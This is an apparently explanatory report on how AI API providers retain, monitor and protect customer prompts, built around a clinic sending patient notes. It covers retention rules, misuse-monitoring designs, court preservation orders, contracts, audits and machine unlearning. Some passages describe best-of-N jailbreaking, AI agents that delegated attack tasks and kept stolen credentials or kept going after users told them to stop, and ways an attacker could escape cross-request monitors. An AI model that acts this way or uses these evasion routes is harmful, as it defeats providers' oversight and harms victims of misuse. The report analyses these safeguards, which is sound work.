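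Providers also differ in what happens when a customer with ZDR tries to use a feature that needs storage. Claude Code blocks such features and shows an error. OpenAI automatically turns off storage for its two main text endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests), but other endpoints may still store data while ZDR is on. Google requires the customer to set `store` to false in each request to its Interactions API. Blocking is safest for a clinic without a full-time engineer, because a mistake produces an error message instead of a stored note.

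### One patient note and two providers

Suppose a clinic in the United States wants to send OpenAI's API a note that contains a patient's name, her penicillin allergy and a scanned referral letter.

The clinic can't send health records under the standard agreement alone. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars customers from submitting health information protected by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. The standard DPA doesn't suit this use either, because under it customers aren't expected to send sensitive data, except what a user includes unexpectedly, and the clinic would send health records routinely.

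With the addendum signed, the clinic sends the note to OpenAI's US address. Cloudflare, one of OpenAI's suppliers, decrypts the request in the United States, and OpenAI's model then writes the summary. The training clause covers both the note and the summary, and by default both may stay in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. If OpenAI has approved the clinic for ZDR, it leaves both out of the logs, though a cache may hold an encrypted, processed form of the text until the next day. If the clinic had uploaded the referral letter to OpenAI's file store instead of including it in the request, OpenAI would keep the letter until someone deleted it.

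OpenAI would also scan the letter's images for child abuse material. If the scanner mistakenly flagged a medical photograph from a clinic that treats children, OpenAI's staff would review it despite ZDR.

Suppose the consultant switches to OpenRouter to save money. The clinic's program then sends each note to OpenRouter, which passes it to one of many providers. The clinic's healthcare addendum and ZDR approval belong to the clinic's own OpenAI account, so they don't automatically cover requests that OpenRouter sends through OpenRouter's account. The clinic would need to ask OpenRouter for equivalent terms before sending any notes.

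OpenRouter doesn't store prompts or responses by default, apart from suspected child abuse material. It keeps metadata, such as the length of each request, and samples a small number of prompts to sort them into categories, which it stores anonymously. It also offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts and outputs to improve its product, which a consultant trying to save money might well accept. OpenRouter has a setting to avoid providers that train on prompts, but says this setting doesn't affect its own use of them. If something sensitive ends up in the clinic's activity logs, OpenRouter doesn't offer a way to delete them.

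The note then goes to the second provider, under that provider's policy. The consultant can add `zdr: true` to each request to ask for zero data retention. By default, though, OpenRouter still lets self-serve accounts use "Safety Retention" providers for these requests, and those providers may keep prompts and responses to prevent abuse. Since 18 October 2026, this has included Google's models on Vertex, where Google may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days. To exclude all Safety Retention providers, the clinic has to select "ZDR only" in its privacy settings, which is the default for enterprise accounts.

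Users of ordinary apps that include a language model also depend on someone else's contract, because they can't get a stronger promise than the app's makers obtained. The makers of the code editor Zed, for instance, require zero data retention from the companies behind the models they host, but Zed's *AI Privacy* makes an exception for models such as Anthropic's Covered Models.

The clinic can use its own agreement through OpenRouter by supplying the key to its provider account and declaring that the account has ZDR. OpenRouter then treats requests made with that key as ZDR. If the consultant declares this while OpenAI is still considering the clinic's application, OpenRouter will send the notes on as ZDR traffic, but OpenAI may keep them for 30 days.

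## Can a provider watch for misuse without keeping prompts?

Under ZDR, a provider can check each request for misuse as it arrives, but it keeps no text to compare with later requests. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI argued that checking requests individually was no longer enough for their most capable models. Anthropic first responded by keeping customers' text. Both companies now offer systems that look for patterns across many requests while the customer holds the text.

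### What a single request can hide

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99.5% of these attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Anyone who saw all 500 together would recognise the attack immediately.

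A provider could catch that attacker without keeping any prompts, by counting how often its filter blocks each account. Counting fails when no single request looks bad. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator might ask either question on an ordinary day. A thief using a customer's stolen access key is similarly hard to spot, because each request may look normal.

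Attackers already spread their work across agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic reported in September. In that operation, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Providers also want to detect agents that go beyond their instructions, for instance by continuing after the user tells them to stop.

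A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). People disagree about how much information it has to retain and who should hold it.

Many customers can't easily let the provider keep their prompts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business has to notify its own customers and update contracts when it lets another company store its sensitive data. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on one of Anthropic's new models because doing so would have exposed its private test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the AI newsletter The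 Batch.

### From the June rule to the November beta

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days. The two share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models, its term for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused.

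The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. It mainly affected organisations with ZDR, which had to turn on retention in a workspace or cloud account to use the models. Their ZDR terms for other Claude models stayed the same.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. It can keep flagged text for up to two years.

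Anthropic expected complaints, and in an August risk report it called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but wrote that it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it had designed so it could keep offering ZDR. On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. A public beta of EFS opened on 23 November.

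Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a minimum retention period of 30 days as the default on every platform. Some headlines suggested that the June rule had gone, including Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. The list has grown from two models to six and includes models designated on 9 November.

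EFS also requires customers to keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can do so in their own cloud storage, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic no longer holds the text for customers who use EFS.

### How the two systems work

With all the options turned on, EFS works like this:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Google, decides who may open it, and encrypts the contents with its own keys.
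2. The customer uses Claude as usual. The prompts and responses go to the customer's storage, and Anthropic or the cloud company deletes its temporary copies.
3. Automated software scans the stored text for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the software and the text stays within its environment.
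4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It doesn't contain any prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security staff look up those transcripts, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't open the transcripts.

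Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud company bills for storage and for moving data in and out. In the September announcement, customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review were three separate options, so a customer should check which ones it has turned on.

OpenAI's system is similar. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant text.

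The August preview also described a second option, in which OpenAI would store the text but encrypt it with keys controlled by the customer. By November, OpenAI's documentation required customer-controlled storage for ZDR with PSP. It also described two arrangements under which OpenAI keeps text from customers who had approval for ZDR:

- Under Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI keeps text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff can't review the text unless the law requires it.
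- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its systems flag, and staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, and use one of these arrangements instead. Its policy therefore differs less from Anthropic's than it appeared to in August. Anthropic applies retention to everyone who uses a Covered Model except those it exempts, while OpenAI gives approved customers ZDR but can withdraw it case by case.

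The table compares Anthropic's default with the two newer systems. In all three, software reads prompts and responses across many requests.

| | Covered Models by default | EFS with all options on | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's own cloud storage | Storage that the customer controls |
| How long it stays there | At least 30 days | 30 days | No period given in the August preview |
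| Who holds the keys | The company storing the text, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider learns from a flag | The flagged text, if a reviewer opens it | An alert and monitoring metadata | The category and severity |
| Who reviews a flag | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| Who pays for storage | No separate charge to the customer | The customer | The customer, for its own storage |
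| Status in December 2026 | In force since 9 June | Public beta for eligible customers | Rolling out since September to approved customers |

### How Amazon turned the rule into a setting

Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many developers, made customers accept the June rule by changing a setting. AWS's *Data retention* describes four modes, which a customer can choose for a whole account or for one project within it:

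- `none` means that Amazon saves nothing to lasting storage and shares nothing with the model's developer.
- `default` follows each model's own policy. Amazon may keep data to prevent abuse, but the developer doesn't receive it.
- `provider_data_share` allows Amazon to keep data and share it with the developer if the model requires that.
- `inherit` passes the decision up to the next level.

Each model has a list of accepted modes. At launch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`. For each request, Bedrock checks the project's setting, then the account's, then the model's default, and uses the first one that isn't `inherit`.

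Suppose the clinic sets its account to `none` and leaves the summariser's project on `inherit`. The project inherits `none`, which isn't on Fable 5's list, so Bedrock rejects its requests to Fable 5 with an error. The consultant could create a second project for experiments with invented notes and set it to `provider_data_share`. Fable 5 would work in that project, but the summariser still couldn't use it.

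Turning on `provider_data_share` allows models to share data, but doesn't mean that every model will. In Amazon's example, a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in the same project stays with Amazon. A large organisation can also restrict its staff to `none`.

This opt-in is a much clearer form of consent than continued use of a service after its terms change, because a customer has to act before any data is shared with Anthropic. At launch there was no button for it, so someone had to send Amazon a command. But the customer couldn't negotiate unless Amazon and the developer approved ZDR for its account. Setting `provider_data_share` for the whole account also opts in every project that inherits the setting.

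The June documents also differed on where the text went. AWS said that Amazon shared prompts and responses from Fable 5 with Anthropic, while Anthropic said that retained data from Bedrock stays in AWS. Both could be true if Anthropic's systems read the text inside Amazon's cloud, but neither company explained this. A customer whose contracts forbid sharing this data would need a written answer.

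### Is it still zero retention?

If ZDR means only that the provider doesn't store text after answering, both systems meet the definition, apart from short-lived copies. But some customers want ZDR so that no copy exists anywhere. Under EFS, a company that doesn't otherwise save its prompts still has 30 days' worth that a thief could steal or a court could demand, whereas under ordinary ZDR it has none.

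For the clinic, which already keeps patients' records for years, storing an extra month of notes in a second place is a modest risk. The extra storage matters more to a software company that has promised its customers not to store what they type, because it would have to break that promise or do without EFS. The article in The Batch also raised the question of whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held by a customer, which neither company had answered.

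The same article distinguished between data that a provider's employees can't see and data that its systems can't see. Software can't scan encrypted text for misuse until it is decrypted, so the scanner needs access to the customer's keys. Holding the keys lets the customer control who else can open the store, but the provider's software can still read the text, and prompts aren't hidden while the model is answering them. OpenAI has begun testing a separate product, Private Inference, that would also hide prompts during processing.

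The privacy of both systems therefore depends on what the scanner sends out. A scanner that reports only "cyber, high severity" reveals little, but the provider writes the updates, and a later version could reveal a great deal by adding a few quoted lines to each alert. Tetali, the leader of OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, listed software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges such designs face in a 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, and argued that encryption and hardware attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. That is plausible, but the guarantees depend on customers or auditors being able to check which code is running.

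### What is lost when the provider can't look

Anthropic accepts that human review of flags is useful, both for confirming real misuse and for clearing false alarms. Under EFS the reviewer works for the customer, which is often an improvement. For example, if the scanner mistook a clinic's notes about a dangerous infection for biological weapons research, a doctor there could clear the flag in minutes, and nobody outside the clinic would have read the notes.

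However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security teams that they now have to staff the queue of alerts. Neither company's announcement gave a false-alarm rate, and the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI's preview had little detail on false alarms beyond the right to appeal. If the scanner wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, a clinic that produced 200 summaries a day would get a false alarm about every 50 days, and a bank with a million conversations a day would get about 100 every day.

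Customer review works best when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the customer then has good reason to investigate. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because a front company that got approval would review its own flags and could report that it found no misuse. The provider could still suspend the account based on the alert, or ask to see the transcripts, but it would have less evidence than under the June rule and would sometimes cut off an honest customer. Limiting these systems to approved customers reduces the problem, which is one good reason for the approval process.

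An attack split between two customers is even harder to detect. Both companies want to detect misuse that spans accounts, but neither announcement explained how a scanner would connect text that different customers store separately. The companies could compare alerts from different customers, but that wouldn't help if each half of the attack looked harmless and produced no alert.

It's also unclear why the period should be 30 days. As Help Net Security pointed out, Anthropic argued only that it needs to store data for a "meaningful period of time", and didn't say how long a period of activity EFS examines at once. An attacker who waited five weeks between steps might escape notice no matter who held the text. Anthropic's September announcement also didn't say how many attacks retained prompts had exposed. Its argument for looking across requests is convincing, but outsiders can't tell how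 much keeping prompts for 30 days improves safety.

### What customers can get now

OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its API documentation now refers customers to Appendix A of that paper for details of Private Retention. In its earlier article, The Batch complained that neither company had shown how its software would read the data, defined what counts as unsafe or published an independent audit.

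Customers apply for EFS through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, but applying doesn't guarantee access. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested the system privately before the beta. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic describes this arrangement as temporary and may change or withdraw it.

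The clinic can probably avoid the retention rule, which covers only the models on Anthropic's list. If the clinic already has ZDR, it can keep that arrangement with any other Claude model. It should run its 300 old notes through one of those first, since summarizing a patient's blood pressure and allergies is unlikely to require a model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability.

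## What happens when a data promise is broken or overridden?

Suppose the clinic's API provider promises to delete patient notes after 30 days but still has them on its servers on day 31. The provider may have broken the contract, a court may have ordered it to keep the notes, or it may have changed its terms, as Anthropic did in June 2026 for its most capable models. The notes are equally exposed to theft in each case, but the clinic's legal position would differ a lot, because a provider that obeys a court order or gives proper notice of new terms usually isn't in breach.

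New terms shouldn't normally apply to data a customer has already sent. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had rented out customers' details after promising not to, and had then applied a looser privacy policy to information it already held. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

### The order to keep deleted chats

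The best-documented override of a data promise came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI, and other news organisations joined in. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them under its normal retention policy and at users' request.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. Wang had refused a similar request in January and had asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court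 order, and the newspapers suing it had given Wang reason to think that the number of deleted chats was significant.

The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, writing that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. Wang refused within days but left OpenAI free to ask again once the facts were clearer. District Judge Sidney Stein also refused OpenAI's request on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it was permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

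The effect on customers depended on their type of account, as OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains.

| Account | While the duty lasted | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI kept chats even if users deleted them | OpenAI still held the chats it had set aside |
| API without ZDR | OpenAI kept prompts and outputs past the usual 30 days | OpenAI still held the data it had set aside |
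| The same accounts, for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | OpenAI kept the data | OpenAI no longer had to hold it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Exempt |
| API with ZDR | OpenAI had stored nothing, so it had nothing to keep | No change |

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) gives no date on which OpenAI may delete the data it had already set aside. OpenAI must still keep logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, most of which have names like those of news sites, wherever the requests come from.

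If the clinic had used OpenAI's standard API in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept the clinic's notes long after the 30 days had passed. The clinic could not have called this a breach, because OpenAI's retention policy makes an exception for data it is legally required to keep. With ZDR, OpenAI would have had no notes to keep. ZDR therefore has an advantage over a promise to delete later, because a court can suspend deletion at any time before it happens.

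OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and said the order didn't change its rules on training. The practical harm to most customers was therefore probably small, but they could no longer delete their data.

Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) conclude in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting possible evidence. They advise companies that hold customers' data to build systems that can pause deletion for one region or group of users. A provider that can do this has a better chance of persuading a judge to let it keep deleting everyone else's data.

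### What the newspapers received

The newspapers wanted OpenAI to hand over its logs as well as keep them. They first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, and the newspapers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

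Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that a chat can be relevant even if it contains none of the newspapers' text. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without consent. One test of fair use is whether the new product harms the market for the original, and a broad sample of chats could show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper.

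Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found the protections adequate. The sample was a small part of OpenAI's logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the material. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes the ruling that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. OpenAI says it has complied.

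Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample of user logs covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. The sample excluded API customers and ChatGPT's business and education accounts. It could still include a note that a doctor had pasted into a personal account, and software that removes names may leave in identifying details such as an unusual illness or a small town.

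In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it hid and destroyed evidence and misrepresented for two years how well it could search its logs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August OpenAI denied violating a preservation order, as Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. One possible penalty would stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence.

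Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not decided by early November whether the training was fair use.

Chats disclosed in a lawsuit can also reach the public, not just the lawyers. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province and others are suing OpenAI, alleging negligence because it closed the shooter's account in 2025 without alerting the police. OpenAI has said that the chats didn't meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly with most of the chats visible, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed them to black out only weapons instructions and one name.

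OpenAI had argued that a federal law on stored communications justified secrecy. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reports that Judge Corley found OpenAI hadn't shown that the law applied. Much of the material was already in the press, and the public interest was unusually strong. A judge would therefore probably be more careful with an ordinary patient's note, but the provider can't promise its customers how a judge will rule.

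### Suing over a breach

If a provider trained on the clinic's notes after promising not to, the clinic would have to prove it, and the evidence would be inside the provider's systems. The clinic could sue and demand internal records, but getting them can take years. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, AsiaOne reported, and is still arguing about logs.

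Suspicious policy wording isn't enough to show that a company broke a data promise. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer filed a proposed class action alleging that the company had disclosed paying users' private messages to train AI. The complaint relied partly on a change to LinkedIn's privacy policy and a statement that opting out wouldn't affect past training. LinkedIn called the claims false. The customer dropped the case nine days after filing it, and their lawyer said LinkedIn had provided evidence that it hadn't trained on private messages.

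Proving loss can be just as hard. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google patient records, with most identifying details removed, for research on predicting patients' health. Matt Dinerstein, a patient, sued both, alleging among other things that the hospital had broken its privacy promises. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he couldn't sue in federal court, because there was no sign that Google had identified anyone in the data or that he had suffered a concrete injury. A clinic would have somewhat more evidence of loss, since it would have to investigate the breach and perhaps notify patients.

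Even then, the contract may limit what the clinic can recover. A common clause caps the provider's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the clinic pays $300 a month, the cap is $3,600, but writing to 6,000 patients at $1 a letter would cost $6,000 before legal fees. Some contracts lift the cap for deliberate misconduct or breaches of confidentiality, so the clinic should look for those exceptions before signing. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as income lost when patients leave.

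If the contract requires arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. This can be quicker and cheaper, but the clinic may get fewer of the provider's documents. The result is also often confidential, so other customers learn nothing from it. Arbitration clauses often stop customers from bringing a claim together, which matters when each has lost too little to justify a case alone.

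The clinic can usually end the contract after a serious breach and require the provider to delete stored notes, but this won't remove the notes from a model already trained on them. A right to audit could help the clinic find out what happened, but large providers seldom let small customers inspect their systems, and many contracts let the provider supply an outside auditor's report instead.

### What a SOC 2 report tests

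The report is usually a SOC 2, for which an independent accounting firm examines the procedures and technical settings meant to protect the provider's systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a provider can have a clean SOC 2 report even if the firm didn't assess its handling of personal information against the privacy criteria.

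A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might choose 25 days and check that the program for deleting old logs ran on each one. This is useful evidence for the clinic because a provider with working access controls and deletion routines is less likely to break its promise by accident.

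A SOC 2 audit is weak evidence about whether a provider trains on customers' prompts. The auditor tests the controls that the provider has described, and if none of them is meant to keep prompts out of training data, the auditor may never look at that data. The audit doesn't include checking the model for traces of customers' text. It can also leave out a cloud company that stores the prompts, as long as the report says so.

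The clinic should therefore read past the first page to find the dates, the headings the auditor used, the list of failed tests and any suppliers left out. If the report covers a period ending in March, the clinic has no audit evidence for a logging system the provider introduced in June.

### When regulators step in

A regulator can demand records without first proving that a customer lost money. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls the clinic a controller, because it decides why and how to use patients' data, and the API provider a processor, because it acts for the clinic. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor:

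- uses the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- keeps it confidential and secure
- gets permission before using subprocessors
- deletes or returns it when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy
- gives the controller the information needed to show compliance, and allows audits

If the provider uses the notes to train its own model against instructions, it counts as a controller for that training under Article 28 of the GDPR. It then needs its own legal basis for using the notes, and would struggle to find one for medical records. The maximum fine for breaking a processor's duties is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and twice that for breaking the GDPR's basic principles.

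In 2022 the French data protection authority fined Dedalus Biologie, which supplies software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after a leak exposed the records of nearly 500,000 people. Two laboratories had asked the company to move data to another program, and it extracted more than they requested. Patients can also claim compensation under the GDPR, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that they must show some damage, however small.

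The United States has no general equivalent of Article 28. The FTC relies largely on its power over deceptive practices. It can act if a company's statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, whether or not the company meant to deceive. In January 2024 FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that secretly using customers' data could be illegal, and noted that the agency had made other companies delete models.

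The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, used millions of faces from those photos to develop its technology, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, but imposed no fine.

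In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy work it had derived from Facebook users' data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data its app had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

Amazon's Alexa case is closer to a broken retention promise. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings for years and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon settled in 2023 for $25 million. The order also barred Amazon from improving its products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

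Amazon paid that penalty under a law protecting children's data. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, but it can get an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. The threat of losing a model may therefore worry an AI company more than any initial fine. However, the FTC chooses its cases, and the clinic can't make it take one.

In the United States, HIPAA gives health records extra protection. Before sending patients' notes to an AI provider, the clinic needs a business associate agreement, the contract behind the healthcare addendum that OpenAI requires. The AI provider may use the notes only as the agreement and the law allow, and must report any improper use to the clinic. The federal health department can penalise the AI provider directly. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, though state law may give them a claim.

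The clinic can get into trouble too. Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 in 2016 to settle allegations that it had given a vendor the X-rays of 17,300 patients without such an agreement. A consultant who tests a summariser on real notes before anyone has signed an agreement could put the clinic in a similar position.

### Contracts with the US government

A large customer can insist on better terms. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Under it, federal agencies must prevent vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent. The law firm PilieroMazza says in its summary, *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies*, that vendors will need a way to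 isolate that data. Agencies must also settle ownership in the contract. The OECD lists protection against dependence on a single vendor among the memorandum's other requirements.

The restriction doesn't cover data that an agency has already published. An agency can also consent to the use of its other data, and it could have a vendor train a private model that only the agency uses.

The memorandum instructs agencies, not companies. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that the government's purchasing regulations would have to change before such directives bound contractors. Until then, a restriction binds a vendor only if the agency writes it into the vendor's contract.

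A vendor that breaks such a clause risks more than it would with the clinic, because the government can exclude it from future contracts. If the vendor knowingly made false claims for payment, the False Claims Act also allows triple damages. Pennsylvania State University agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it hadn't met the cybersecurity requirements in its defence and NASA contracts. A similar case over AI training would still need evidence of what the vendor did with the data.

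### Why deletion is hard after training

A provider can delete a stored note by finding the file and its backups, but it can't remove the note from a model trained on it this way, because training doesn't put the note in one place. Each example slightly changes many weights, and the effect of each later example depends on those changes.

In a toy model with a single weight that starts at 0, each training example has a target and moves the weight halfway towards it. The clinic's note has the target 8, so it moves the weight to 4. The next example has the target 2, so it moves the weight from 4 to 3. If the provider then tries to remove the note by subtracting the 4 that it added, the weight becomes −1. Without the note, the second example would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the note also changed the effect of the next example.

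The sure way to get the right answer is to retrain the model without the note. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and the provider must know which data to leave out. The provider would also have to deal with any smaller models it had trained on the original model's answers.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed to delete data if they plan for it. They can divide the data into ten equal parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. Removing one note then means retraining only one of those models, on a tenth of the data. This can make the combined model less accurate, and developers normally train a large language model as a single system.

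Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with some of these methods still retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. The figure rose to 83% after the models were quantized to 4 bits, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of the change.

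A regulator can avoid the technical problem by ordering the company to delete the whole model. The EU's data protection authorities said in a joint December 2024 opinion that this could be appropriate in some cases, but that any measure has to be proportionate. Everalbum's face-recognition models served one small company. But deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use, because it learned from one clinic's notes, would harm many people who had done nothing wrong, and a regulator or judge seems unlikely to order that. If the developer has published the weights, an order also can't recall copies already downloaded.

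More realistic remedies are money, a ban on further use of the notes, a filter that stops the model from outputting them, and removing them from the data before the provider trains its next model. None of these removes what the current model learned from the notes. If the clinic ever agrees to training, it should ask the provider to train a separate adapter and use it only for the clinic. The provider can then delete the adapter without changing the base model.

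## Can a customer check what a hosted model service is doing?

An auditor or a court can demand a provider's records, but the clinic sees only the replies to its own requests. It can learn quite a lot from those replies about which model produced them, but almost nothing about what happened to the notes. It needs evidence from the provider's hardware to find that out.

### Why a provider might serve a different model

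The simplest reason for a provider to serve something other than the model it advertises is to save money. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at a twentieth of the price of GPT-6 Sol, so a reseller that charged for Sol and served Luna would cut its bill by 95%. A company that hosts an open-weight model can save money less noticeably by quantizing it. A busy provider might also send overflow requests to a different model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

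Accidents can look much the same to a customer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that went unnoticed for weeks in Anthropic's own service. The bug kept the model from choosing the most likely next word, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

### Comparing two sets of answers

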